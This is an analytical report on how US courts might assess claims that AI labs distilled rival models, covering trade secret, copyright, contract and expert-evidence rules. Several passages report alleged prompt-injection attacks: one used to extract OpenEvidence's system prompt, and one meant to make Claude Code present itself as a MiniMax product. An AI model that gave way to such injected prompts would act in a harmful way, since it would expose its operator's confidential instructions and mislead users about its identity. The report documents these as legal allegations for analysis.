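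Nobody knew what share of Compulife's database its competitors had taken, but the court accepted an inference from the commercial results. Compulife's revenue fell, fewer people asked for free trials, fewer of those who did became paying customers, and quotes generated by its software kept appearing on a rival site. A provider might point to customers it lost to the student model, but it would have to separate the effect of distillation from everything else that made the student attractive.

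Tishler thinks that a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. A provider would probably have a stronger case on improper means than Compulife did. The statute expressly lists misrepresentation, which could cover opening accounts under false names. Diaz and colleagues stress that Compulife's site didn't limit the number of quotes or ask users to accept any terms, whereas AI providers limit use and require users to accept terms. Even if each account's requests looked human, the accounts together could still collect far more than a person could.

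The provider would have a weaker case that a secret existed. Compulife's database existed before anyone asked for a quote, and the quotes revealed what was in it. A model generates each answer on demand, so even a million answers don't reconstruct a document the provider had kept hidden. The Eleventh Circuit also noted that scraping can be perfectly legitimate, and it gave weight to the fact that the competitors had copied the order of Compulife's copyrighted code to do it. Its ruling doesn't bind the federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

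### Reverse engineering and terms of service

The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so a company may buy a rival's product, take it apart and build its own version. An accused developer can argue that it did the same when it paid for access to a model, studied its answers and trained a competing model. The provider can reply that it sold only the use of its model and that the buyer had promised not to use it this way.

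The law is unsettled on whether such a promise turns lawful reverse engineering into improper acquisition. In early 2025, the law professor Camilla Hrdy noted in a piece for Rutgers that some courts have treated access in knowing violation of terms of use as improper by definition. She contrasted this with the federal computer crime statute, under which the Supreme Court has indicated that breaking a contract isn't necessarily an offence. Courts have a reason for caution, because if every breach of terms counted as improper means, a company could take away its customers' right to reverse engineer by adding one sentence to its terms.

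A case filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 might have settled some of this. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical questions, accused a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (prompts written to make a model disregard its instructions) to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt and use it to develop a rival product. Members of the public could ask only two questions a week, while medical professionals had unlimited access after giving a licence number, so the complaint also raised the question of access under false pretences.

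Pathway answered that prompting a public interface was lawful reverse engineering and that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to anything non-public, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. No court ruled on these arguments. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing separately, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit that October, planning to pursue the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence also settled a similar suit against a third company, Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

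Even a victory for OpenEvidence would have only partly helped a provider complaining of distillation. A system prompt is a specific text that its owner keeps hidden, so if the defendant obtained it, the claimant can compare the two versions directly. The claimant can't make that kind of comparison with a model's general skill at reasoning or programming.

### From access to use

A defendant uses a trade secret inside its own systems, so courts let a claimant prove that use indirectly, from the defendant's access to the secret and signs of the secret in its product. Beck Reed Riden treats *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019) as a model for this kind of proof. WeRide, which develops self-driving cars, accused former executives of taking its source code to a new company, AllRide. WeRide could not yet examine AllRide's code, but its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the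 driving abilities that AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide.

AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put theirs elsewhere. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. The court granted a preliminary injunction. Other courts have allowed cases to proceed on similar inferences. In one case, a company that had previously been unable to make a compact hose released one after seeing a rival's confidential designs. In *Autodesk*, two programs shared the same bugs.

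Fast development is weaker evidence against an AI company. All the leading laboratories release models with new abilities every few months, and a jump in performance could come from a better training method or more computing power. The order of releases may help the defendant, as Moonshot argued about Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger evidence would be a feature that has no purpose of its own and is unlikely to have come from anywhere but the alleged teacher, such as an inherited watermark. A general similarity in style is much weaker evidence than that.

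Proving that people connected with the defendant had access may not be enough. In *xAI v. OpenAI*, xAI alleged that eight engineers and executives had left it for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI, but didn't allege that OpenAI had received the material or put it into its systems. California law also doesn't treat possession of a secret as misappropriation, or presume that employees will use what they know in a similar new job.

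xAI had weakened its own case by obtaining an order that temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew his job offer. Since Li never started, the court had no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint in June, this time without permission to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she held that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

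The case concerned departing employees and did not decide whether distillation is lawful. It is relevant because a provider must also connect individuals' conduct to the company it is suing. This should often be easier in a distillation case, because employers are usually liable for what their staff do as part of their jobs, and a researcher who collects answers from a rival's model during a large, organised campaign is probably doing so for the employer. If the answers came through only a few accounts in researchers' own names, it would be less clear whether the researchers were acting for their employer.

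An accused company may admit accessing the model but deny training on its outputs. Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it was standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI". Tishler points out that validation and distillation can look much the same in the account records. To prove training, the claimant would need something like the randomised comparison of sent and unsent answers, or the defendant's own datasets and logs. Validation is no defence, however, to a claim that the defendant acquired a secret by improper means, because that wrong is complete once the defendant obtains the secret.

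A claimant can demand those datasets and logs in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Beck Reed Riden therefore advises claimants to first build an inference strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and to demand by the day they file that the defendant preserve its engineering records. A negative test of the model's replies needn't end a case if the training set turns out to contain the teacher's answers.

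A start-up might build its product on a published model that someone else distilled in breach of the provider's terms. To hold the start-up liable for using a secret, the provider would normally also have to prove that the start-up knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from someone who had acquired it improperly. A test can show that the start-up's model descends from the teacher, but not what the start-up knew. A detailed public accusation might give later users reason to know, though it's unclear how much checking a court would expect of them.

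### Copyright and the ownership of answers

A copyright claimant has to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Part of the second element is copying in fact, which means that the defendant's text came from the claimant's. Without direct evidence, the claimant can prove this by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the texts have probative similarity, meaning resemblances that are more likely if copying took place. Some courts don't require proof of access if the similarity is so striking that independent creation is practically impossible. If a student model reproduced a page of a teacher model's meandering reasoning word for word, the similarity might meet that test.

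The other half is substantial similarity, which concerns only the parts of the work that copyright protects. In *Compulife*, the competitors had copied 84% of the code at issue, but much of it was unprotected, including the obvious label "BirthYear" and the use of round buttons for choosing one option from a list. After removing such elements, the trial court counted 27 copied lines out of 347, or about 8%. The appeals court agreed with that filtering but sent the copyright claim back because the trial judge hadn't considered whether copyright protected the arrangement of the whole code. A similarity score between two models' answers would need the same filtering, because copyright doesn't protect facts, methods or style.

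A provider will probably fail at the first element, ownership. US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so nobody owns the copyright in an answer that a model wrote by itself. A person who substantially edits an answer may own the edits, but that person is usually the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic also generally assign any rights they have in the answers to their customers. A provider might still own passages that its employees wrote and the model repeats, such as parts of a system prompt.

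This is the main difference between distillation and *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, in which a developer trained an AI system on material derived from a competitor's text. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal database whose human editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. ROSS Intelligence was building a rival search engine and hired a contractor, LegalEase, to prepare about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions.

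Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that copying was proved by comparing the headnotes, the memo questions, and the court opinions that both dealt with. Because anyone may copy those opinions and both texts drew on them, some resemblance between the headnotes and the memo questions was inevitable. ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the court opinion. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed them all and concluded that for 2,243, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

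The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes Judge Bibas as calling a question that looked more like the headnote than like the court opinion "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying". He also decided that he needed no expert to judge substantial similarity, since he was an ordinary user of headnotes himself. A judge could not rely on personal experience in this way to compare token probabilities.

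A public text could be used to distinguish distillation from a shared source, as a control much like the earlier version of the student in a comparison of losses. Suppose a teacher's answer, an example in the student's training set and a public textbook all explain the same theorem. If the training example follows the textbook's wording as closely as the teacher's, it proves little, but if it repeats the teacher's unusual illustration and order of steps, and the textbook has neither, the teacher is the more likely source.

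The evidence in *ROSS* was the training material, not the finished product. ROSS's search engine returned passages from court opinions and generated no text of its own, so its output could hardly have revealed the wording of the headnotes. A claimant in a distillation case who obtains the student's training data could likewise search it for the answers in the provider's records, and would then need the statistical tests much less.

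On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed the judgment for Thomson Reuters. ROSS no longer disputed that the contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their work, so the appeal didn't test the method of proof. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also held that ROSS's use of them wasn't fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, because ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes similar reasoning in Bibas's earlier ruling, which found that the use wasn't "transformative" because it served no further purpose.

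A developer that distills a rival's chatbot to compete with it would struggle to distinguish itself from ROSS on that point. But it would need a fair use defence only if copyright covered the answers. The ruling has critics even as applied to human-written text. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That doctrine would exclude many short answers to factual or mathematical questions, whether a person or a model wrote them.

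### Contract claims and usage records

A contract claim does not depend on secrecy or authorship. The provider has to prove that the defendant agreed to its terms, broke them and, in most states, caused a loss. What it has to prove about training depends on the term it relies on. OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", according to Tishler, so collecting answers for another purpose might not breach that term. If the terms ban false registration details or automated bulk collection, a breach is complete before any training begins, and the provider's own records may be enough to prove it.

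Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic's February accusation presented the collection of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts as a violation of its terms, which fits the second kind of claim. To win on that basis, Anthropic would have to prove who operated the accounts, but not that any particular student model had learned from Claude.

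The provider also has to prove that the operator accepted the terms. In *Cvent v. Eventbrite* (2010), a scraping case that Diaz and colleagues cite, a federal court in Virginia gave little weight to terms of use that the website didn't display where a reasonable user would notice them. Requiring customers to click "I agree" when they register usually avoids this problem, even if a customer gives a false name.

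When the parties have signed a licence, the claimant knows who received the data but still has to prove what the recipient did with it. Fastcase, a legal publisher, sued Alexi, which had licensed its database of court decisions under an agreement that limited use to a stated purpose. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the data to train and run a commercial AI research product. Alexi denied any breach. Fastcase also alleges that Alexi's customers can open the licensed court decisions directly. That use would be visible without access to the model's training, which gives Fastcase an advantage over most distillation claimants.

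A contract normally binds only the parties to it. If a laboratory buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, the reseller has broken the provider's terms, but the laboratory may never have agreed to them. The provider could instead sue the laboratory for interfering with the reseller's contract, a claim Thomson Reuters also brought against ROSS. It would generally have to prove that the laboratory knew of the contract and either meant to cause the breach or knew that a breach was practically certain. Messages between the laboratory and the reseller would be much better evidence of this knowledge and intent than any test on the student model.

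Loss may be the hardest part of a contract claim to prove. If the laboratory paid the normal price for every answer, the provider has already received its fee. Its complaint is that it lost customers to the student, and to quantify that loss it has to estimate how much worse the student would have been without the answers. A claimant that can't do so may receive only a token sum, though it can also ask the court to order the laboratory to stop collecting answers. If the laboratory is foreign, the provider must first find a US court with authority over it, and then assets from which to collect.

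## Whether the tests would be admitted and believed as expert evidence

Jurors can't tell by themselves whether a fall in a student's loss on a teacher's answers is evidence of distillation, so a claimant needs an expert witness to explain it. In a US federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert's testimony, which is called admissibility. If the judge allows it, the jury decides how much the testimony proves, which lawyers call its weight.

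### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony. Under the version in force since 1 December 2023, the party that calls the expert must show the judge that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
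4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter of the committee that drafted the change, explains that many judges had let the jury decide how much insufficient data or misapplied methods should weaken an expert's testimony. The amendment makes clear that the judge must first decide whether the data are sufficient and the methods were properly applied.

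The "more likely than not" standard applies here to whether the expert's work is reliable, not to whether the defendant distilled the model. A judge can therefore admit a well-validated test that only doubles the odds of distillation, and exclude a test that yields a p-value of 10⁻²⁶ if nobody knows how often it leads to false accusations.

Judges assess a scientific method by the factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. The committee's reporter observes that both sides can find support in *Daubert*, where the Court recommended cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence but also made the judge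 a gatekeeper. Some state courts instead look mainly at general acceptance.

The committee's official note to the 2023 amendment is relevant to distillation tests because it covers "feature comparison", meaning evidence that two items share features, in both civil and criminal cases. It recommends that the judge get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, and it warns forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their methods are subjective. Distillation tests are partly subjective even though software computes the score, because the investigator chooses the prompts, the candidate teachers and the reference model.

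An expert also has to stay within what the research covers. Rawat and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy in naming a student model's teacher when the student had a single teacher and that teacher is on the list of candidates. An expert who cited that result as proof that a commercial model with many training stages was distilled would overstate the evidence, and the judge could exclude the opinion under the fourth condition.

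### The stalled rule on AI evidence

A separate proposal, Rule 707, would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), gives the example of a machine-learning program that compares two works of art for similarity. If a testifying expert relies on such a program, Rule 702 already applies. Most distillation tests, including style classifiers and methods in which one language model judges another's replies, would reach a jury through a testifying expert.

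Rule 707 would matter if, for example, an employee who didn't know how a commercial style classifier worked ran a competitor's texts through it and brought the printout to court. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that the gap in the current rules concerns witnesses who aren't experts (abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Many commentators thought its term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes fears that the rule would cover routine location data and surveillance footage, and that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts it required. In May the committee declined to recommend adoption and redrafted the rule. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence", ordinarily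 requires an expert to explain the system, and requires notice to the other side.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, the relevant rule for distillation tests is Rule 702.

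### The example of forensic matching

Courts have in the past accepted confident experts whose error rates had not been measured. In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, reviewed forensic methods that compare features such as hair, fingerprints, bite marks and the marks guns leave on bullets. Examiners had told juries that their conclusions were "100 percent certain" or that their error rate was zero. The Justice Department and the FBI reviewed old hair-comparison cases and initially found that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where that testimony was used against a defendant at trial.

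In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people. This is the share of matches that were wrong, which can differ greatly from the false positive rate, the share of true non-matches that a test wrongly reports as matches. Suppose a distillation test flags 100 models, and 11 of them were not distilled from the suspected source. If the investigator tested only 22 such models in total, the false positive rate is 50%. An expert who gave the jury only the 11% figure would make the test seem much more reliable than it is.

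The FBI's work on bullet lead is an even closer parallel. Its chemists compared the composition of bullets, but in 2004 the National Research Council found too little data to support a definitive link between two bullets with similar lead. An investigator who measures how closely a student's style matches Claude's, without knowing how many unconnected models would match just as closely, also has too little data to support a definitive link.

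PCAST sets two requirements that a distillation expert would also have to meet. Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels suited to its intended use. Validity as applied means that the expert used the method properly in the case. A method that worked on student models with known teachers could still fail the second requirement if the expert ran it on a commercial service with a hidden system prompt or unknown sampling settings.

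Most distillation tests are at the stage DNA analysis was at in 1989, when a New York court excluded DNA evidence because laboratories had no consistent way to declare a match or calculate how often one would arise by chance. Scientists then developed reliable procedures, and analysis of DNA from a single person became the standard by which other forensic methods are judged.

### Applying the factors to each method

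No US court appears to have ruled under Rule 702 on any of these methods in a distillation case, so the last column of the table is analysis rather than case law. The error counts come from the studies of each method.

| Method | Tested on | Error rate | Likely ruling and reason (analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Public models and deliberately altered copies | Exact for the basic permutation test; estimated from 141 unrelated pairs for the robust version | Admit to prove weight reuse, because the calculation follows from how training treats hidden units. Exclude as proof of distillation, which it doesn't measure |
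| Writing style | Small students and public models with known teachers | 0 to 11 wrong calls in 19 when the true teacher was missing, depending on method and type of text | Admit as evidence of resemblance. Exclude the conclusion that the student trained on the teacher, because a shared source could explain it |
| Shared errors | Hundreds of models' answers to exam questions | None for distillation | Admit rare errors that the expert has checked against control models. Exclude raw agreement, because unrelated models often agree |
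| Membership inference on ordinary texts | Models with known training data | Measured for those models, but not measurable from outside for the suspect | Probably exclude as proof of training on particular answers |
| Randomised comparison of sent and unsent answers | Apparently untried on distilled language models | Calculable from the random draw | Probably admit, if the expert first shows that it works on known students |
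| Comparison with an earlier version | 19 small students and seven of DeepSeek-R1's; repeated on two groups of 19 | 0 to 5 wrong calls in 19 originally, 3 to 12 in the repeat; never measured on models without a teacher | Uncertain. A judge might admit the ranking of teachers but not the verdict of distillation |
| Watermarks | Small students trained on marked and unmarked answers | Calculable from the secret key, and checked on 100 unmarked students | Admit, if the provider chose the key beforehand and the test avoids repeated contexts |
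| Linking accounts to a company | No published trial | None | Admit the logs. The attribution depends on the analyst's reasons |

The other *Daubert* factors separate the methods less clearly. Many of the studies have been reviewed at machine-learning conferences, but reviewers there don't normally rerun the experiments. Replication is more informative. When Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an earlier version, they got at least twice as many wrong calls for unfamiliar teachers as the original, and a defendant's lawyer would certainly raise that.

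Distillation tests also seem to lack agreed standards. Two competent experts could choose different reference models for the same student and name different teachers. An expert could answer this objection well by fixing every choice in advance and running the test blind, but few published accusations describe such precautions. Blind testing would also reduce confirmation bias, which contributed to a mistaken fingerprint identification after a terrorist bombing in Spain.

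General acceptance is weakest for membership inference. A defendant could show the judge Zhang and colleagues' paper, whose title states that membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on particular data. Zhang and colleagues do endorse the randomised version of the test.

But judges sometimes admit weak methods. The committee's reporter mentions "linguistics patterns" among the questionable disciplines whose experts courts have let in. Style evidence could reach a jury even if its error rate is poorly known. Shared errors could be just as persuasive, because anyone can understand two models giving the same strange answer. The jury would need an expert to explain how often unrelated models do this.

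Whether a court admits an expert's opinion can depend on how it is worded. Suppose an expert tests 59 independent control models and all of them score below the suspect. The expert could properly testify that probably fewer than 5% of such models would score as high as the suspect, but not that there is a 95% chance that the defendant distilled the teacher.

### Account records and the government advisory

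A provider's usage records raise a different problem, hearsay. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. Business records are an exception. OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 803* gives an older wording of the conditions. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied its contents, at or near the time. The business must have kept it in the course of regular activity, as a regular practice. A records custodian can testify that these conditions were met or certify it in writing.

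The opponent can still keep out a record by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. Course notes from Indiana University treat computer records like any other business record. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in 2015 and held that a map marker Google Earth had generated automatically wasn't hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The same reasoning would cover an automatic log of times, accounts and token counts, though the provider would still have to show that its logging system worked. The provider could present 151 million exchanges in a summary chart, as long as the other side could examine the underlying records.

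Anthropic's analysts inferred that a network of 5,380 accounts belonged to Moonshot, and the company used that conclusion in a public accusation. Because analysts reached the conclusion afterward and no server logged it at the time, Anthropic would probably have to call an analyst as an expert in court and satisfy Rule 702. It could strengthen that testimony by measuring an error rate. For example, it could have 20 volunteers run networks of accounts through resellers and count how often analysts who didn't know about the exercise assigned those accounts to the wrong operator.

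The accused developer can also use its own records. University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* includes an exception for the absence of an entry from regularly kept business records. A developer that logged the source of every dataset could offer the lack of any entry for the teacher's answers as evidence that it never used them. This evidence would be weak if some training data had not been logged.

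Rule 803(8) is the hearsay exception for public records. In civil cases, the text reproduced by Counsel Stack admits factual findings from a legally authorised investigation unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. The Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that these findings can include conclusions and opinions based on a factual investigation. A provider might therefore offer the September 2026 advisory to prove that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers.

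A judge should probably refuse to admit the alert from the NSA, CISA and FBI, although no court seems to have considered the question. The agencies don't explain how they linked particular teachers to particular students, and several of the dates they give are impossible. They present the document as an alert with recommended defences, and mention no hearing or other opportunity for the accused companies to respond. If some of the information came from American AI companies, those companies' statements would also need their own hearsay exception, and a provider that cited the alert after supplying information for it would in effect be quoting itself.

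The advisory could still lead to better evidence. The agencies allege, for example, that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to make Anthropic's Claude Code tool treat itself as a MiniMax product. If this happened, Anthropic's logs might contain the prompts, and a jury could read them instead of relying on the agencies' account.

### From a complaint to a verdict

A test that isn't good enough for trial can still help a claimant start a case. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so it doesn't apply to the allegations in a complaint. The claimant's lawyer only has to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that evidence supports the allegations or is likely to after discovery. PCAST similarly says that criminal investigators may use exploratory methods that wouldn't meet the standard for trial.

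For an unfamiliar teacher, a positive result from the comparison with an earlier version raised a starting probability of 20% to only 39%. This may justify looking further, but it doesn't meet the preponderance standard.

If account records had already raised the probability of distillation to 50%, the same result would raise it to 72%, but the test's small samples are consistent with any figure from 57% to 88%. A jury that found for the provider on this evidence would be relying mainly on the account records.

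The complaint has to connect the test to a recognised legal wrong. Many courts require a trade secret claimant to identify its secret in some detail, and Beck Reed Riden cite a scholar's warning that a company can't simply claim whatever its algorithm does as the secret. They also suggest searching the defendant's papers and patent filings before suing. In a distillation case, a technical report describing the source of the fine-tuning data could be more useful than another statistical test.

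Discovery covers material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, even if it wouldn't be admissible at trial. A modest test can help the claimant show relevance and keep the request narrow. If the student's text became much more similar to Claude's between two versions, the claimant could ask for the data from that stage of training instead of all the data the developer has collected.

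### What discovery can add

The training data is the most useful thing to obtain, because the claimant's expert can search it for the provider's answers, first for exact matches and then for close paraphrases. The expert also needs the training logs and configuration files that show which datasets each run used, since a stored file may never have been used in training.

Data-purchase records can show who sold the answers and what the seller said about them. They may name the wrong teacher model, since some resellers secretly substitute cheaper models. The claimant can demand the reseller's records separately if a US court has jurisdiction over the reseller.

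Internal messages can show why engineers collected the answers and whether they knew the source was forbidden. The hearsay rule normally doesn't exclude messages that the defendant's employees wrote about their work when the claimant offers them as evidence. A message such as "swap in the Claude traces before tonight's run" would connect the collected answers to training more directly than any test of the finished model.

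The main problem with comparing versions is the lack of a close reference model. Intermediate checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, would solve this. With checkpoints from just before and after the disputed fine-tuning, an expert could measure the effect of that stage alone, then check the result against the training data.

Even complete records may not show how much the teacher's answers improved the student. Beck Reed Riden quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as acknowledging in 2024 that the company had not solved interpretability, the problem of explaining what happens inside a model. Controlled retraining avoids this difficulty by comparing models trained with and without the disputed data.

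Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark before fine-tuning. An expert fine-tunes it five times with the disputed answers and gets an average of 72%. Five runs with the same amount of replacement data average 70%. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of one point, the two-point difference has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63 points. The difference is 3.2 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the developer could have gained ten of the twelve points with the replacement data, so the teacher's answers account for only two.

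The parties would probably argue over what should replace the data. Leaving the data out would exaggerate its benefit if the developer could easily have bought or written something similar. A judge might also find retraining a large model disproportionately expensive. Courts more readily order a party to hand over existing files than to run new experiments, so the claimant's expert might have to run them with the checkpoints and data that the defendant discloses.

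### Confidentiality, lost data and foreign defendants

Each side in such a case would ask a competitor for some of its most valuable secrets. A judge can issue a protective order that allows only outside lawyers and independent experts to examine the material, on computers without an internet connection. The order can also bar those experts from working on competing models for a time. The provider's prompts and answers need similar protection, because many belong to customers who are not involved in the dispute.

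These arrangements can fail. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, its lawyers searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024 they reported that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their search results.

Companies must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data once they anticipate a lawsuit. If a developer fails to do so and nobody can restore or replace the data, the judge can order measures to offset the harm to the other side. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable (an adverse inference), or decide the case against the developer, only if the developer intended to deprive the claimant of the evidence. Routine deletion of an old checkpoint before anyone complained wouldn't justify an adverse inference.

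In *WeRide*, the self-driving car case, AllRide kept deleting emails automatically after the preliminary injunction, and its staff moved to an application with disappearing messages. In 2020 the judge imposed terminating sanctions for this, which ended AllRide's defence, and WeRide won without having to prove to a jury that AllRide's software contained WeRide's code.

The duty to preserve evidence also applies to the provider. A company that publicly accuses a rival and is considering a lawsuit can't delete the disputed prompts and answers on its normal schedule. If it did, it could lose its best evidence and the means to run a randomised comparison, and the defendant could ask for sanctions.

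Most of the laboratories that Anthropic has accused are in China, which makes discovery much harder. A US court first needs authority over the defendant. It may have that authority if the defendant accepted terms that chose a US court or directed enough of its business at the United States. Even then, China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China unless the government approves. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that such laws don't prevent American judges from ordering companies to hand over evidence, but a judge has to weigh the foreign country's interests. A company with few US assets may also refuse to comply.

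The claimant can still seek records from US cloud companies, subsidiaries and resellers. If the developer has published the student's weights, experts can also run every test that needs only those weights, even if the developer doesn't cooperate. Neither the records nor the weights can fully replace the training data.

If the defendant never appears, the court can enter a default judgment. The court then generally treats the complaint's well-pleaded factual allegations as true, except those about the amount of damages, so a provider could win without anyone cross-examining its expert. The judgment might let the provider seize the defendant's assets in the United States, but it would not be evidence that the expert's test worked.
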